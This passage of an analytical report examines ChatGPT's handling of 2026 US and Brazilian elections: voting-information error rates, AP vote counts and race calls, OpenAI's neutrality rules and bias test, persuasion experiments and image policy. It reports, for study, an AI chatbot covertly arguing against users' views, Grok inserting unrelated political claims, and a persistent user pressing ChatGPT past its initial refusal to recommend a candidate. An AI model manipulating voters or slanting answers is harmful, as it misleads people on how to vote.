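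The October figure of one in ten is the best available estimate of how often ChatGPT gets voting procedure wrong. It is recent, the questions resemble real searches, and it excludes bias and missing links. The June test is a better guide to the kinds of mistakes to expect.

### Tests before and after the Democracy Works connection

None of these tests clearly measures ChatGPT with the Democracy Works connection in place. States United and Forum AI finished testing before OpenAI published its plan. The June test came after the plan but months before OpenAI confirmed on 20 October that the connection was live. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not fully reflect the partnership.

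It is less clear whether the other two tests took place before or after the launch, because OpenAI didn't give an exact date. Innovating for the Public Good published its October results on 26 October, so its sample may contain answers from both periods. The Washington Post published four days after OpenAI's confirmation. Collecting and checking 3,000 guides probably took longer than that, but the connection could have been running for some time before OpenAI announced it.

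Repeating the June test now might not solve the problem. OpenAI promised to provide the voting information in ChatGPT, and a test through the developer API might not include it. The researchers could then find no improvement because they had tested a product without the new feature.

A proper comparison would ask the ChatGPT app or website the same questions before and after the launch, in the same states and languages. The questions should cover the information the connection supplies and include difficult cases, such as someone who has just moved or a polling place that changed that week. Researchers should allow follow-up questions, and scorers shouldn't know which period each answer came from.

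They would also need a comparison group, because OpenAI might release a new model or change its web search in the same month. Elections in places with fewer than 5,000 people would work well, since the Democracy Works data generally doesn't cover them. If wrong answers fell from 10% to 4% on elections in the database and from 10% to 8% on elections outside it, the connection would account for about four of the six percentage points. Claude would make a poor comparison because Anthropic also works with Democracy Works.

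Detecting a change in the error rate would require a larger sample than most of the 2026 tests had. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 435 independent answers in each period. De la Fuente and colleagues had 150 ordinary answers per model in each language and asked each question once. Asking each question several times would help, because models can give different answers to the same question, but repeating one question 435 times would not replace asking a wide range of questions.

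Researchers should also save the Democracy Works record behind each answer so they can tell what needs fixing when an answer is wrong. If the record has the wrong address, the error came from the database or from what the election office supplied. If the record is right and ChatGPT gives a different address, the connection between ChatGPT and the database isn't working properly.

Frequent testing would make sudden changes easier to spot. In February 2026, partway through States United's study, Google began replacing its written election answers with lists of links. The share of Google's answers that mentioned a state election site in their text fell from 55.6% to zero. Metaxa and Engler argue for continuous monitoring of how AI systems handle politics in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026). *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the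 2024 US Election* (2025) set a precedent by collecting answers from 12 models almost daily for about four months, using more than 12,000 election questions.

Outside researchers who didn't collect answers before the launch can no longer do so, but OpenAI could measure the connection's effect directly by asking ChatGPT the same questions with it switched on and then off. It could do this for any upcoming local election. At the June test's price of about $0.175 per GPT-5.5 answer, 870 answers would cost around $150. Checking them against each election office's rules would cost more.

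## Live vote counts in the United States and Brazil

Once polls close, people stop asking how to vote and start asking who won. Under OpenAI's plan, ChatGPT answers with data from the Associated Press (AP), the news agency that many American newsrooms rely on for election results. A good answer has to keep three things apart:

- A vote count is the running, unofficial total of ballots reported so far.
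- A race call is a news organisation's declaration that a candidate has won. It has no legal force.
- A certified result is the final result that the responsible election authority declares, often weeks after election day.

### How a lead can change hands twice

Suppose two candidates, Reyes and Holt, run for governor in a state where 970,000 people vote. All the numbers here are invented.

| When | Ballots counted | Reyes | Holt | Leader | Status |
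|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9:30 p.m. | 400,000 | 212,000 | 188,000 | Reyes by 24,000 | No call |
| Wednesday, 1 a.m. | 700,000 | 338,000 | 362,000 | Holt by 24,000 | No call |
| Wednesday, 3 p.m. | 940,000 | 477,200 | 462,800 | Reyes by 14,400 | Newsrooms call it for Reyes |
| Three weeks later | 970,000 | 490,100 | 479,900 | Reyes by 10,200 | State certifies Reyes |

The first batch comes from polling places in smaller counties and puts Reyes ahead. Overnight, election offices add 300,000 mail ballots, 58% of them for Holt, who takes the lead. On Wednesday a large county that favours Reyes reports 240,000 election-day ballots, delayed by an equipment fault, and Reyes goes ahead again. The lead changes twice only because of the order in which offices report.

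By Wednesday afternoon, about 30,000 mail ballots remain. In a two-candidate race, the trailing candidate needs more than 1/2 + L/(2R) of the remaining ballots to win, where L is the leader's margin in votes and R is the number of ballots left. Holt, who is behind, would need more than 74% but won 58% of the earlier mail ballots, so a newsroom can safely call the race.

That calculation depends heavily on the estimate of R. If 90,000 ballots remained instead of 30,000, Holt would need just over 58% of them, almost exactly the share Holt has been getting, so calling the race would be reckless.

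If someone asks ChatGPT at 1 a.m. who won, it should say that Holt leads, a large county has yet to report, and nobody has called the race. Holt eventually loses, so it would be wrong to say that Holt had won.

### How the AP counts votes and calls races

The Associated Press (AP) builds its US count from local figures. White's *Q&A*, an AP explainer from the 2014 midterms, described a network of local reporters, in nearly every county and in New England's towns and cities, who got totals from officials and phoned them in. The AP says on a 2024 product page that it also checks these totals against county and state websites and electronic data feeds. This should catch many typing mistakes, because a wrong number from one source won't match the others.

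The AP also has to estimate how many votes are left to count, as Google explains on a help page about the AP results in its search engine. Election offices often don't know the exact number because some states accept mail ballots that arrive after election day.

Before the Associated Press (AP) calls a race, it asks whether the trailing candidate could still catch up under any circumstances, according to its guide to the November 2025 elections. The formula above can't fully answer that question, because analysts also have to judge how the remaining ballots will split. OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024) describes how they compare partial results with an area's past voting. An area can break sharply from the statewide trend, but such changes usually take several elections. In the invented race, analysts would have known at 1 a.m. that the missing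 county normally favours Reyes, and would have distrusted Holt's lead.

PBS News Hour Classroom's *Monitoring the midterms* (2026) reports that the Associated Press (AP) declared winners in more than 11,000 primary races in 2026, and quotes David Scott, who runs its election services, as saying "our certainty is our standard." The AP's *AP adds OpenAI as elections customer* (2026) puts the agency's accuracy at 99.9% across nearly 7,000 races in 2024, which would mean about seven mistakes. That is a very good record, but the figure is the AP's own, and the error rate in tight contests may be higher because most of those races were probably not close.

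FOX 11 Los Angeles' *How some US news organizations will make midterm race calls* (2026) notes that other newsrooms use different data and methods. The Associated Press (2024) wrote in its guide to race calls that other organisations' decisions have no bearing on its own. Between ABC's call of the Senate and the AP's, "ABC has called it and the AP has not" would have been a better answer than yes or no.

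### Brazil's central electronic count

In Brazil, a single authority, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE, its Portuguese initials), runs national elections, adds up the votes and declares the winner. Brazilians vote on electronic machines, adopted in the 1990s to combat fraud, and results usually arrive within hours, according to ABC News' *Lula secures victory in Brazil's election, but faces challenge* (2026).

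When voting ends, each machine prints a paper tally and saves an electronic copy. Local election offices send the electronic copies to the court, whose computers add them together. Officials also post the paper tally at the polling place, so parties and journalists can compare it with the figure the court publishes for that machine.

This leaves much less room for race calls than in the US. Brazil has no postal voting, so no large batch of mail ballots can reverse the lead days later. The court itself announces the winner on election night, once the remaining votes cannot change the outcome. It formally confirms the winner later, normally in December, by issuing a diploma.

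The AP's role in Brazil is less clear. OpenAI names it as the source of counts for both countries, but the AP's announcement covers only US results. The agency could hardly collect totals from hundreds of thousands of machines by itself, so its Brazilian numbers almost certainly come from the court. If so, ChatGPT's Brazilian counts can't be more current than the court's published figures.

The court's national count for president stopped at 64% at about 7 p.m. on 4 October, the day of the first round, and resumed at 84% at about 8 p.m., according to Agência Brasil's *Congestionamento no sistema de dados gerou atraso na apuração, diz TSE* (2026). The court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, blamed congestion in its data system. Jornal de Brasília's *Sistema do TSE trava durante apuração presidencial e deixa resultados parados* (2026) reported that evening that state results kept updating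 during the delay.

Social media posts soon suggested that the pause had affected the count. The court denied this and said that only the national display of results had failed, for about 50 minutes (Meio News, *TSE explica falha de 50 minutos na divulgação dos votos*, 2026). Four days after the vote, Projeto Comprova's fact-check *Interrupção na divulgação dos resultados não afetou a totalização dos votos* (2026) also concluded that the pause had not affected the machines' votes or the final total. The court planned a new technical routine for the runoff.

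Because of the delay, a chatbot relaying the court's figures at 7:45 p.m. could have queried the source and copied the number correctly but still given a figure that was 45 minutes old. The user needed the time of the last update, and giving the time of the query instead would have made the problem worse by making the old number look current.

### What OpenAI licensed from the AP

The agreement runs from 27 May 2026 through the 2028 general election, so it covers the next presidential race as well as the midterms. The AP described the data as vote counts for "national, state and local races in major American cities". The limit to major cities presumably applies only to local races, since governors and senators are elected statewide. A mayoral race in Chicago would be included, but a sheriff's race in a rural county might not be, in which case ChatGPT would have to search the web for the results.

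OpenAI could use the data as soon as the deal was announced, but it promised to show counts only from the autumn. Many states held primaries in between. These would have been a useful rehearsal, with real counts and race calls but lower stakes than in November. OpenAI did not announce plans to use them that way.

In an earlier deal, in July 2023, OpenAI licensed part of the AP's archive of news stories, and the AP got access to OpenAI's technology and expertise. The Associated Press (2023) did not disclose the price. The deal did not cover live results, and in 2024 ChatGPT sent people to the AP and Reuters for them, in about 2 million responses over two days by OpenAI's count. The 2026 agreement allows ChatGPT to give the results itself.

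### Does ChatGPT get race calls as well as counts?

The public evidence doesn't establish whether the data OpenAI licensed from the AP includes race calls as well as vote counts. OpenAI promised "live vote counts" in May and again in October, without mentioning race calls either time. The AP's announcement also describes the data as vote counts, but it quotes Scott as hoping the deal will help OpenAI's tools tell people "who Americans have picked", which would be hard to do with counts alone.

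The Associated Press (AP) says on its 2024 product page that race calls come with its standard vote count product. This is the best evidence that OpenAI receives race calls, though the company may have bought a different package. On election day, WPXI reported that ChatGPT would use the AP "for calling elections", but it didn't attribute this to anyone, and the reporter may have used "calling" loosely.

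If the feed includes race calls, ChatGPT can look up whether the AP has declared a winner. If it doesn't, ChatGPT has to infer a winner from the vote counts or find a news report, and either could go wrong in the invented race at 1 a.m. OpenAI could settle the question by stating which fields ChatGPT receives and displays.

### When the latest number is not enough

ChatGPT saves past conversations, so someone who asked about the invented race at 9:30 p.m. and reopens the chat the next morning will still see Reyes ahead by 24,000 votes, unless OpenAI displays results in a panel that refreshes. If the person then asks "Is she still winning?", the model has to query the AP again instead of relying on the earlier number. Screenshots can't update. Every count should therefore include the time of the last update and the estimated share of ballots counted, so that readers can tell when it is old.

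OpenAI promised vote counts only after polls close. Before that, ChatGPT should explain that there are no results yet and say when to expect them. Web searches may turn up figures that look like results, because some states publish how many registered Democrats and Republicans have already voted, but these figures don't show whom those people voted for.

Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *How can The Associated Press call races right as polls close?* (2022) explains that the AP can declare some winners as soon as polls close, before officials release any votes. The AP can do this in lopsided races, using surveys of voters and an area's voting history. A race can therefore have a declared winner and a count of zero for a few minutes. A chatbot that has only vote counts would tell the user that there is no result, while one with the AP's calls could name the winner but should explain why the count is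 still zero.

In Brazil's runoff on 25 October, a Supreme Court justice extended voting nationwide by two hours, minutes before polls were due to close at 5 p.m. ABC News reported that many polling stations were already packing up when the news arrived. A chatbot relying on the published timetable would have told a voter at 5:15 p.m. that it was too late to vote. The AP's vote counts wouldn't have corrected that error, and Democracy Works supplies only US voting information, so ChatGPT would have needed a new web search to find the extended hours.

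**Early claims of victory.** Candidates sometimes declare victory before the count is complete. The AP's policy is to report such a claim if it is newsworthy, make clear that the AP has not declared a winner, and explain why the race is too early or too close to call. ChatGPT could do the same. In the invented race, if Holt claimed victory at 1 a.m., a web search would soon find headlines such as "Holt declares victory", which ChatGPT could misreport as "Holt won".

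A slow count can also help a losing candidate cast doubt on the result. CBS News' *Why some 2026 races won't be decided on election night* (2026) warned on the morning of the midterms that some candidates might call delays a sign of fraud, even though delays are normal. The AP took four days to call the 2020 presidential election for Joe Biden. So when someone asks why there is still no winner, ChatGPT should explain what remains to be counted, which requires more information than a vote total.

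**Recounts.** Suppose Reyes had finished 1,940 votes ahead, a margin of 0.2 percentage points. Many states order an automatic recount when a race is that close, and the AP has generally not called a race when a recount is likely and could change the outcome. The feed might then show a complete count with Reyes ahead for weeks, but no winner. Counts alone would not distinguish this race from a finished one, which is the strongest reason to include calls.

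**Disputed results.** Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva won Brazil's runoff with more than 64 million votes, against just under 60 million for Flávio Bolsonaro. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) reported that Bolsonaro refused to concede and asked for an annulment, citing the extended voting hours. ABC News' *Lula mobilized millions to win Brazil's election* (2026) reported that Donald Trump was also disputing the outcome by the next afternoon.

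The question "Who won?" still had a clear answer that day. The electoral court had declared Lula the winner, and its president, whom Bolsonaro's father had appointed to the Supreme Court, recognised the victory. ChatGPT should have named Lula and added that Bolsonaro was contesting the result. The challenge was important news, but calling the race undecided would have given it too much weight.

### What is known about the three election nights

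Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of the election results ChatGPT gave on 4 October, 25 October or 3 November. Judging by OpenAI's October update, counts were probably available for Brazil's runoff and the US midterms. OpenAI gave no launch date, so nobody outside the company can say whether ChatGPT showed users the stalled count of 4 October.

Thousands of people would have seen an obvious failure, such as ChatGPT naming the wrong party as the winner of the Senate, and it would probably have become news. Smaller mistakes, such as a count that lagged by 20 minutes or the word "won" in a race the AP hadn't called, could easily have gone unnoticed. The lack of a scandal is therefore modest evidence against obvious failures and almost no evidence against smaller mistakes.

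The tests closest to election day did not cover live vote counts. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported on wrong voting facts and candidate recommendations the day before the midterms. The Washington Post tested voter guides using addresses in every US county, and *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reported that the companies' data partnerships had not prevented significant errors. But copying a vote count is much simpler than writing a voter guide, so the error rates shouldn't be applied to vote counts.

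The Brazilian research is more relevant to how chatbots might handle a disputed count. Mori (2026), in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*, reported on a study by the research centre InternetLab that found AI tools' answers had reinforced distrust in the electoral system. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) describes a study of eight chatbots that mostly got election facts right but still cast doubt on the voting machines. Both articles appeared before the first round, so neither covers results. Nobody seems to have tested what chatbots told Brazilians who asked, during those 50 minutes, whether someone was rigging the count.

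Researchers can't recreate those nights, because ChatGPT's answers depended on the data available at the time. For the next election, they could choose a sample of races in advance, ask ChatGPT about each one every 15 minutes, and save the AP's count and calls at the same times. They could measure how far ChatGPT's counts lagged behind the AP's and how often it named a winner before the AP did. The sample should include plenty of close races, since a chatbot that always names the current leader will look accurate in landslides. Chicago's mayoral election in February 2027 would be a good opportunity to try the method, if the licence covers it.

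## Political neutrality in ChatGPT's answers

OpenAI promised neutrality on questions that have no correct answer, such as who should win an election. In its May plan, the company committed to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". It also said it designs the model not to manipulate users or hide relevant facts and viewpoints to nudge them in a particular direction.

The detailed rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. The rules described here are from the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* doesn't mention political objectivity. The closest item is about handling false premises in users' questions.

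### What "objective by default" means

Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT must not steer users towards an agenda of its own. OpenAI's definition of steering includes psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, leaving out certain viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics. If someone asks whether the wealthy should pay more tax, ChatGPT should give the best arguments on each side without choosing one.

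Users can change the neutral default. Someone who says taxes are bad and asks ChatGPT to change their mind should get a one-sided case for taxes. But users can't switch off the ban on targeted political manipulation. ChatGPT may write a candidate's speech to the general public, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor.

The two rules conflict when a user asks ChatGPT to persuade them about a candidate. OpenAI's example is a 41-year-old father of two daughters who is leaning towards Candidate X, cares about AI policy and wants ChatGPT to change his view. In the approved answer, ChatGPT declines to tailor its persuasion to him but offers information on his interests and general arguments for Candidate Y. OpenAI reasons that otherwise anyone could get around the ban by posing as the person they want to manipulate. The difference between this answer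 and tailored persuasion is slight, because the answer still includes information selected for a father of young daughters.

The promise covers ChatGPT, not every product that runs on OpenAI's models. Another company can instruct a model to argue against affirmative action in its app, for example, and OpenAI acknowledges that the app's users may not know about the instruction. OpenAI also concedes that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec, so the document is better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of how ChatGPT behaves.

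### Accuracy, equal treatment and refusal

An answer can be accurate without being neutral. If ChatGPT is asked about the invented candidates for governor, Reyes and Holt, and lists four criticisms of Reyes but none of Holt, the answer is slanted even if every criticism is true. An answer can also be neutral but inaccurate, such as one that describes both candidates fairly but gives the wrong election date.

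ChatGPT can be neutral without giving every claim equal space. OpenAI wants it to give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence for them. Equal weight would have misled people about Brazil's disputed runoff, for example. Roughly equal space makes more sense on whether to cap rents, where people disagree about values as well as evidence. But someone has to judge how much support each view has, and that judgement can be slanted.

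Equal treatment can also mean giving both sides the same quality of help. If ChatGPT writes a lively speech for Reyes, it should write an equally lively one for Holt. Anthropic's tests of Claude focus on this kind of equal treatment.

OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal to answer as a form of political bias. Chatbot makers have often relied on refusals for election questions, though, because a refusal appears to favour neither candidate.

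### OpenAI's test for political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published on 9 October 2025, describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics drawn from party platforms and cultural disputes. OpenAI wrote five versions for each topic: one neutral, two mildly slanted and two emotionally charged. On immigration, the neutral version is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins "Our country is being invaded".

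OpenAI looks for five kinds of bias in the answers:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint, for example by putting their words in scare quotes
- amplifying the slant of the question
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several views are legitimate and the user didn't ask for a one-sided answer
- refusing a political question without a reason the Model Spec allows

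GPT-5 thinking, a language model, follows detailed instructions to score each answer from 0 to 1, where higher means more biased. OpenAI also wrote reference answers to refine and check this grader, and even those score above zero.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of up to 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower, which implies scores between 0.07 and 0.10, depending on which older model it used for comparison. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little or no bias. Charged questions produced a moderate amount, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones. The bias usually took the form of opinions presented as the model's own, one-sided coverage and amplified language.

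OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. Most of those answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be higher. Jonathan Nagler of New York University found that political questions made up 5% to 18% of queries in collections of Grok and ChatGPT conversations, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026). If 5% of the answers in OpenAI's sample were political, less than 0.2% of political answers would have shown signs of bias. If only 0.5% were political, that upper limit would be 2%.

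Neither the May plan nor the October update included scores for newer models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in July 2026, so the GPT-5 scores are a poor guide to the models voters used that autumn.

A bigger weakness for elections is that OpenAI left web search out of the test, on the grounds that separate systems find and select the sources. ChatGPT needs search for almost anything recent about a candidate, and the choice of sources can slant its answer. The sample questions OpenAI published also concern policy and culture, not candidates. The test therefore shows more about how ChatGPT handles policy questions, such as whether taxes should rise, than about how it compares candidates.

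### Objections to the test

OpenAI defined bias, wrote the questions, ran the test and announced the results. It defends this approach by saying that publishing its definitions and methods helps others build their own tests and lets the company hold itself accountable. At least one outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), has checked OpenAI's models against the company's own rules. It covered 16 models from six developers. GPT-4.1, which is older than GPT-5, scored 79% on average but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better on presenting varied political opinions.

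Users' impressions are less favourable. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people in a study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular language models. A small change to the prompt led many models to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. A perceived slant isn't proof of a real one, since a correct answer can look biased to someone who dislikes it. But OpenAI wants people to trust ChatGPT to be objective, and its test doesn't measure whether they do.

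The choice of grader is another problem, because GPT-5 thinking scored its own answers along with those of the other models and may overlook slants it shares with them. OpenAI wanted a test it could run continually, which would be slow and expensive with human graders. But GPT-5 can be too lenient. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes using GPT-5 to check the company's own automated grader on 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them looked helpful but didn't engage with the request. Anthropic's test had different instructions, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI's scores are wrong. OpenAI could check its grader by having Democrats and Republicans score a few hundred answers without knowing which model wrote them, then publishing how often they agreed with the grader.

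Some critics also question whether refusals belong in the score. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, finds it hard to see refusals as political bias except from the viewpoint of the American right's campaign against censorship. Bernard also notes that AI companies face accusations of bias against conservatives. OpenAI says it counts refusals because declining to discuss a polarising subject "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative".

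OpenAI's argument that refusals are a form of bias seems too broad for elections, because a chatbot that won't discuss either candidate hasn't endorsed anyone. Refusals are clearly biased when they are uneven, for example if ChatGPT will criticise one candidate but not the other. This matters little for the GPT-5 results, though, because OpenAI found that political refusals were rare.

### "Whom should I vote for?"

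NPR reported in October 2026 that people were asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote. Pew's October survey showed that this is a minority use, and Nagler found that people asked for facts much more often than for judgements.

ChatGPT may decline to recommend a candidate but still offer to help. In CommonWealth Beacon's *What if AI tells us how to vote*, the writer describes asking ChatGPT, without logging in, whom to support for mayor and city council in Somerville, Massachusetts. ChatGPT's reply began "I won't tell you who to vote for", and it then offered to set out the main candidates and their positions.

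Persistent users can get ChatGPT to suggest a candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta who considers himself a libertarian. Before Georgia's May primary, Johnson asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. It resisted at first, but when he told it to rely on voting histories, it suggested Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. Johnson found this easier than reading the newspaper, as he used to, but he wasn't sure everything was correct.

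A flat refusal would have avoided any risk of a bad recommendation, but without help, a voter facing a long list of candidates may pick a familiar name or skip the race. Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in California, faced 61 candidates for governor before he turned to Claude. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the newspaper that most voters are unlikely to spend hours researching their options at a county clerk's office.

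A neutral summary fits OpenAI's rules best. ChatGPT would describe where Reyes and Holt stand on the main issues, link to sources and leave the decision to the voter. It would still have to choose which issues to cover and in what order. A summary of 61 candidates would also be too long for most people to read.

Matching candidates to a voter's stated values is the most convenient option, but the result can depend on choices the voter never sees. Suppose a voter agrees with Reyes on housing and schools and with Holt on taxes. If all three issues count equally, Reyes wins two to one. If taxes matter three times as much to the voter as each other issue, Holt wins three to two. If Reyes hasn't published a schools policy and ChatGPT treats that as disagreement, equal weighting produces a tie.

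Gaps like that are common in local races. Velez warned that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media, because their views are easier to find. Campaign strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to use, such as bullet points. David Rand, a Cornell professor who used AI to choose candidates in a school board election, cautioned that it tends to mirror users' biases. AI can also match voters with candidates based on false information, as the errors in AI-written voter guides showed.

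ChatGPT can match a voter with candidates and remain neutral if the voter supplies the values and asks for the comparison, because it is then applying the voter's priorities instead of its own. It should show each candidate's position on the issues the voter named, with sources, and say where it found no position. If the voter still wants a single recommendation, ChatGPT should first ask which issues matter most to them.

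A different problem arises if ChatGPT guesses a user's politics and adjusts its answer without being asked. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on a project by Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III, who think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias. Some variation is harmless, since people with different priorities should get different matches. Detecting harmful variation would require asking the same question from accounts with different histories, and OpenAI's fixed set of questions isn't designed for that.

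### How much chatbots can change people's views

Several experiments suggest that chatbots' answers can influence people's political views, which makes neutrality more important. In one, reported by the University of Washington, Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from either the standard ChatGPT or a version with a liberal or conservative bias. Members of both parties who used a biased version were more likely to lean towards its side than those who used the standard one.

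AI can also be more persuasive than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human persuader. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

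The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. They averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to short messages at human speed, it only tied with debaters given extra coaching. This makes one-sided coverage the most worrying item on OpenAI's list, because a long series of facts that all favour Holt could persuade someone without ChatGPT stating an opinion.

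Those systems had instructions to persuade, and participants had agreed to discuss the policy. In ordinary use, however, a company that wanted to influence people might do it covertly. In May 2025, for example, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. They built their own chatbot and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view whenever the subject came up naturally, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot,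 and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, the covert arguments had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21.

Velez and colleagues emphasise that there was rarely an opportunity for the covert chatbot to mention the policy. Even after they added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, 40% of participants in the covert group never saw the policy mentioned. But this can't explain the whole gap between the covert and open conversations. If the entire covert effect came from the 60% who did see a mention, it would be about 0.06 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.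 A passing remark is probably a weak way to persuade someone.

The result is reassuring about people who use ChatGPT for recipes or homework, but less so about people who ask it whom to vote for. People who ask have already started the kind of political conversation that the covert chatbot had trouble starting, so a slanted answer could influence them more. However, ChatGPT has no instruction to persuade, and the 21-point figure is not a forecast of its effect.

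Neither experiment measured votes. Velez and colleagues calculated the 1- and 21-point effects by reanalyzing answers to a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as if it were a ballot measure, counting neutral answers as votes against. The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, whereas many voters have long-standing party loyalties. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI shifted voters' candidate preferences, but a preference stated in a survey can change before election day.

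The 21 points came from answers given immediately after the conversation, but a voter might consult ChatGPT weeks before voting. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues on attitudes to social media, the persuasive effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations over three weeks. The effect on an actual election would be harder to measure. Researchers could use US voter records to check whether a chatbot changed turnout, but those records don't show whom people voted for, so researchers would have to rely on what voters told them.

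## Which election images ChatGPT will make

People treat photographs as evidence, so a fake photo of someone dumping ballots could do more harm than a slanted paragraph. AI images are also now "all but impossible to discern from genuine ones", Bernard wrote in June 2026.

When a user asks for a deceptive election image, an image generator can avoid supplying a convincing fake in three ways:

- Refusal means that it makes no image.
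- Quiet removal means that it makes a realistic image but leaves out the incriminating detail, without telling the user.
- Stylization means that it keeps the whole scene but draws it as a cartoon-like illustration.

If a user asks for a photo of a poll worker hiding ballots, quiet removal might produce a realistic image of a worker holding ordinary envelopes, while stylization would produce a cartoon of the worker with the ballots.

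Refusal protects voters best, but it also turns away satirists and teachers. Quietly removing the problematic detail is the weakest response because the user still gets a realistic picture and needs only one small edit to put the detail back. ChatGPT used to refuse such requests. Michigan Public (2024) reported that ChatGPT declined to depict someone stuffing a ballot drop box, on the grounds that people could interpret the image as promoting or depicting election fraud.

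### The rule of 20 October

OpenAI now stylizes requested images that show election interference or "may discourage voting". Its October update did not include a start date or examples of either category.

OpenAI argues that a cartoon is less likely than a realistic picture to pass as "documentary evidence", and that the rule leaves room for illustration and social commentary. In *ChatGPT's Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, Pearl (2026) reports that Josh Lawson, the company's head of elections, told the technology site CNET that the aim was to "degrade the evidentiary value of an image" and make misuse harder. Under the rule, ChatGPT can still draw a cartoon mocking ballot fraud, but it won't make a fake photograph that could be used to frame a poll worker.

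The 2024 campaign offers some support for this reasoning. Fortune (2024) found that many of the AI images circulating at the time, such as one of Donald Trump riding a cat and holding a rifle, were too absurd to be mistaken for real. They still spread widely, so a cartoon can convey a political message without fooling anyone.

A cartoon can also mislead through false information in its words. For example, someone might ask for a poster telling people to vote on Wednesday 4 November, the day after the election. Drawing it as a cartoon wouldn't protect voters, because posters are often illustrations. OpenAI's bans on election interference and demobilization still apply to cartoons, but to enforce them here ChatGPT would have to refuse the request or correct the date, and OpenAI didn't say which it does.

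The other main objection is that OpenAI's rule applies only to OpenAI. Someone who gets a cartoon from ChatGPT can use another company's generator to make a realistic version. The rule may still deter people who act on impulse, but it won't do much to stop an organised campaign.

The technology newsletter Platformer called the policy "clever" in the subheading of a 27 October column by Casey Newton. Newton returned to the subject a week later in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (2026). The policy is a clever compromise between refusing and complying. How well it works depends on whether ChatGPT follows it consistently.

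### The Brennan Center's tests from February to August

The most thorough evidence on election images comes from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University. Its researchers tested major AI tools between February and August 2026. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the three-part study.

**Text.** The researchers posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, drawing on the profiles and social media posts of real election deniers. They presented six chatbots with false claims, such as that voting machines were rigged or that large numbers of noncitizens vote. All six rejected every theory, even when pressed repeatedly. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's June test, the models rejected about nine in ten such claims.

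The details were much less reliable. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, discussed the results with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. A third of the answers contained a factual error, a third had broken links or misleading citations, and half had at least one of these problems. For example, Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker couldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

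Norden said many of the broken links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down. He agreed that the chatbots might do worse on new false claims than on ones fact-checkers have already debunked, though he expects most new claims to repeat familiar themes.

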